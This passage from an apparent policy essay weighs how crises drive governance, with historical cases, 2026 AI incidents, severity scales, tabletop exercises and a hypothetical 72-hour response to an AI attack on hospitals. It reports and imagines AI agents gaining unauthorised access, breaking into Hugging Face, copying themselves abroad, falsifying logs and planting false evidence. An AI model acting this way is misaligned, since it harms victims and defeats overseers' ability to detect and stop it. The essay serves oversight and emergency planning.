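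### Crises as openings for agreement

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, a London think tank. They argue that binding global rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present. The United States has no reason to accept limits from abroad when it can regulate its own companies. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Countries such as Britain care more about attracting investment. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while an industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

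A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compared three earlier crises to see when this happens.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, and officials understood how the failures spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to respond. Governments then turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

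In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. One researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web domain. Britain later centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

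COVID-19 did far more harm than either, yet it led to little lasting cooperation. Governments argued over where the virus came from and whom to blame, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and a suitable institution already exists. This is plausible, but three hand-picked cases can't show how often crises lead to agreement. An AI emergency could also resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If an American company's agent damaged hospitals in China, Beijing would have an obvious culprit and less reason to see the danger as shared.

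The study recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt soon after a crisis. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language in advance. They would write the text in modules, so that governments could adopt, for example, a part on AI-designed biological weapons without the rest. Questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and national sovereignty could wait until governments were ready to bring the agreement into force. Postponing these questions makes a draft easier to write, but they are the most divisive ones, and negotiators would have to settle them when time is shortest.

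### Two agreements that began as drafts

#### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected radioactive particles. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

No general treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn anyone. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, experts working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had written guidelines for how countries should share information and help one another in a nuclear emergency. The agency published them in 1984 and 1985, but governments were unwilling to make them binding.

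Chernobyl changed their minds. Government experts met in Vienna that July and August and drew on the guidelines to draft two treaties in four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One, which took effect in October, requires a country to report at once the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The other, which took effect the following February, sets out how countries ask for and offer help.

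Neither treaty lets the IAEA shut down a reactor, and countries can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. This suggests that a major AI incident could quickly lead to a duty to warn other countries, especially if someone had already drafted it. An international power to halt AI systems would probably take much longer.

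#### The hydrofluorocarbon amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced ozone-damaging chemicals that countries had agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed amending the protocol to phase down HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own version the same year. India, China and several Gulf states objected, partly because they thought HFCs belonged in the separate climate negotiations. The North American countries kept submitting revised drafts. In 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on the issue, and in 2015 India submitted its own proposal. Nearly 200 countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It gave richer countries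 until 2019 to start cutting their use of HFCs, and gave India and some other hot countries until 2028 to freeze theirs.

Wilkinson and colleagues present the amendment as a draft that was ready years before the politics allowed it. That is true, but no sudden crisis forced governments to act. The drafts were useful because they gave negotiators something specific to argue about for seven years, and those arguments produced the different timetables. The case supports writing an AI agreement early, but it gives no reason to wait for a disaster before negotiating.

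### A law passed in 45 days

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A House committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it with a new text shortly before the vote, and few members had time to read it. Only one senator voted against the final bill. Officials had asked for several of its surveillance powers before the attacks and failed to get them.

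Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The next year, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended the programme.

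Having a text ready helped Congress pass the Patriot Act faster but did not make it a better law. Congress set some of the Act's powers, including section 215, to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly renewed them. An AI shutdown law drafted in advance would need public hearings early enough for its opponents to find its faults. Frazier's warning about emergency powers applies to drafting them as well as to using them.

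### What the incidents of 2026 changed

By 5 December 2026, neither Congress nor the Australian parliament had passed a law in response to the year's AI incidents, though Australia had moved further. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, he said the government would require AI companies to report breaches, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026). The official review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, but did not release the review's findings. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports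 that legislation should follow in early 2027 and that the government has yet to specify the penalties.

The shutdown bills stalled in Washington, and the Security Council's September meeting created no new powers. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that there is no federal plan for what should happen once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. All three passed these laws before the Hugging Face break-in.

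Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that these incidents were too small, since nobody died and most people never noticed any disruption. But they could say the same of any incident that didn't lead to a law, which makes the argument hard to test. Australia's response is better evidence for the argument, because a breach with little direct effect still moved the government from discussion to a legislative plan.

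*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

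### If the warning never comes, or misleads

Planning around a warning shot is risky because there may not be one. A student wrote in a column for The Progressive, an American magazine, that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself", and that by the time it does it may be too late. An AI agent that falsified its logs could do great damage before anyone noticed. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best for a similar reason, and would rather governments agreed on rules before a disaster. A response plan is worth having even if no catastrophe comes, because a reporting desk and an up-to-date list of contacts would also help with a breach as small as the Medicare one.

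Leaders might also see the warning but misunderstand it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and other machines, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants who blamed China treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, participants thought the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. It would be very difficult to work with China while preparing for a conflict with it.

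A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. By then, a government that had wrongly blamed another country could have been mobilising against it while needing its help. Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A plan could start with those while investigators looked for the culprit.

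The third danger is that people will use a real incident to pass rules they wanted anyway. A company that sells closed models might use an attack to argue for banning open ones, even if its own model was responsible. An official who wants more control over AI companies could ask for a general licensing system after an accident that a better reporting rule would have prevented. Publishing drafts early would help, because after an incident lawmakers could ask whether each provision would have made a difference.

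### What a plan needs

The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, its main statement of AI policy, leaves gaps in US preparedness and open questions about who has authority to act. RAND's 2025 report (Somani et al.) advises governments and developers to prepare for loss of control with a shared definition of it, agreed criteria for detecting it, and better tracking of computing resources. It also recommends that developers write clear procedures for escalating a problem, practise them regularly, and have containment measures that are fast and flexible. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough, particularly if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

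Like Truby's proposal for a UN-backed framework, RAND's recommendations leave open the exact triggers and who would decide.

#### Triggers and a severity scale

The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation. Its upper warning levels depend partly on how many of these appear and how widely. Level 3 means that several incidents in deployed systems show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large-scale.

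These levels are useful for tracking a growing danger, but they would work poorly as triggers for a halt. The Hugging Face break-in began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, yet it harmed an outside company, which suggests level 4. An emergency scale should depend on what a system has done and whether anyone can stop it, not on whether its developer had released it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this by grading loss of control by severity and duration, from a "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

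The illustrative scale below attaches an action to each grade.

| Grade | What has happened | Who acts | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system got around its developer's limits but did no known harm outside the company | Developer | Stop the activity; report it within 72 hours |
| 2 | It entered outside computers without permission | Developer and the government's AI testing office | Report within 24 hours; preserve records; warn the victims |
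| 3 | It is causing serious harm, or its developer cannot stop it | A named senior official | Decide within six hours whether to seek a targeted halt; warn other governments |
| 4 | It is causing serious harm in several countries, and nobody can reliably stop it | Head of government | Consider wider halts; ask other governments to act |

Under this scale, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access soon after an internal team noticed it, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The government might not have acted on the report, but it would have known whom to ask when Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown intruder. The scale would still depend on developers' honesty. A company could avoid grade 3 by claiming it was about to regain control, so officials should be able to raise the grade themselves based on evidence from a victim.

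#### A named decision-maker

Wilkinson and colleagues want national emergency powers to activate automatically under specified conditions, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. It would be safer for a trigger to start the decision process and for a person to decide whether to order the halt, since the first reports of an attack may be wrong. The plan should name that person and at least one deputy, and one of them must be reachable at all times, including nights and weekends.

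The official who decides whether to halt an AI system should probably not be a minister whose job is to promote the national AI industry. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a government failure and moving against a strategic asset. A minister responsible for promoting the industry would face that conflict every time.

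#### Reporting and contact lines

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. A reporting deadline helps only if the report reaches somebody who understands it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an address for public tips and was not read for more than a day. Each developer and government should have a staffed emergency number and call it regularly to check that somebody answers.

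They also need a way to talk if an agent is reading their messages. Players in one of the RAND exercises realised that a rogue agent might have compromised ordinary communications. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. A separate phone line and a paper list of numbers would be an inexpensive backup.

Players in all four RAND exercises wanted international cooperation that included China, and thought a private channel to Beijing would help. The notification mechanism that the US and Chinese governments discussed in September could serve as that channel. China has some interest in the problem too. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese standards committee TC260 added preventing loss of control to the principles of its AI safety framework in 2025.

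#### Exercises

The US government held its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. The four-hour exercise involved more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. It helped the cybersecurity agency CISA work out whom to contact at companies, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later held a second exercise and planned to use the lessons in a playbook on sharing information, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

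Later exercises dealt more directly with frontier models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory amid signs of foreign interference. The institute concluded from this and another exercise that policymakers knew too little about the consequences of losing control.

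The European officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. In the second half of the scenario, an open-weight model appeared with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards, so their influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer much use. They found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

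These findings agree with one another, but they come from people talking through imaginary events. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four RAND runs were current or former government officials, and each run lasted two hours. Discussion also doesn't test whether a shutdown system works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September even though a person had acknowledged the alert within minutes. Some exercises should therefore include switching off a real model without warning the staff on duty.

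#### Conditions for lifting a halt

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from cases where a system works against the people trying to control it. After an accident, operators could restore service quickly, much as they would reset a circuit breaker. In an adversarial case, the restrictions should stay until someone verifies that the danger is over. Officials may not know at first which case they face, so the plan should let them start with the stricter rule and relax it as evidence arrives.

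The June order against Anthropic applied "until further notice", and officials gave different accounts of what would end it. A better plan would let a halt end only after the developer had identified the cause, fixed it, and let independent testers try to reproduce the failure. Investigators would also have to search specified places for copies of the system. Requiring proof that no copy existed anywhere would make the halt permanent, because nobody could provide it.

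### The first 72 hours, worked twice

Suppose that at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, hospitals in three American states start losing patient records. The cause is an AI agent that an Ohio firm built from a licensed frontier model. It runs on rented servers in Virginia and has copied itself to a server in the Netherlands. The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm refuses to stop it without a court order. In both versions of this scenario, the law is the same and a judge eventually finds enough authority to order a shutdown. The timings are illustrative.

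Without a plan, each hospital calls its own security contractor and the local police. Federal officials notice the pattern on Saturday evening, then spend the night arguing about whether criminals or China are responsible. The White House puts one department in charge at 9 a.m. on Sunday. Its staff look for a contact at the model's developer and reach a lawyer, who wants a formal demand before handing over a list of customers. Investigators identify the Ohio firm at 11 p.m. Government lawyers draft an application from scratch, and at 3 p.m. on Monday a judge orders the firm's servers in the Virginia building switched off. US officials contact the Dutch government that evening, but the copy in the Netherlands is still running when the 72 hours end.

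With a plan, the hospitals report to one emergency desk. By 4 a.m. on Saturday the duty officer has seen the same commands in all three states and graded the incident at 3. The named official has also taken charge by then. The official tells hospitals which connections to close and warns other governments, including the Dutch, before anyone knows who is responsible. The developer's emergency team provides its customer list by noon, and investigators find the firm at 3 p.m. Lawyers complete an application they had drafted months earlier, and the judge signs the order at 11 p.m. The Dutch authorities find their copy on Sunday, but a clinic's software shares the server, so they don't agree to switch it off until 5 p.m.

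| Decision | Without a plan | With a plan | Does preparation speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an emergency, and who is in charge? | Hour 32 | Hour 3 | Yes |
| Which firm is running the agent? | Hour 46 | Hour 14 | Yes, if the developer keeps good records |
| Should a judge order a shutdown? | Hour 62 | Hour 22 | The paperwork, but not the judgement |
| Should the Netherlands stop its copy? | Undecided at hour 72 | Hour 40 | The request, but not the answer |
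| Did a person or government direct the attack? | Unknown at hour 72 | Unknown at hour 72 | Not by much |
| Is it safe to lift the halt? | No agreed test | An agreed test, but no result yet | Not within 72 hours |

The Virginia servers stop 40 hours earlier in the second version, which could spare many hospitals. Most of the time saved comes from knowing whom to call and having documents ready, neither of which requires a new law. Officials in both versions still have to guess how much a shutdown might harm other people, and the Dutch government has to weigh its own clinic against American hospitals.

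Preparation could also speed up a mistake. If the agent had planted evidence pointing to an innocent firm, the faster process might have switched off that firm's servers by Saturday night while the real attack continued. The first order should therefore be easy to reverse. It should stop the machines and preserve everything on them. Any decision to delete the model should wait until investigators have had time to check that it is the right one.
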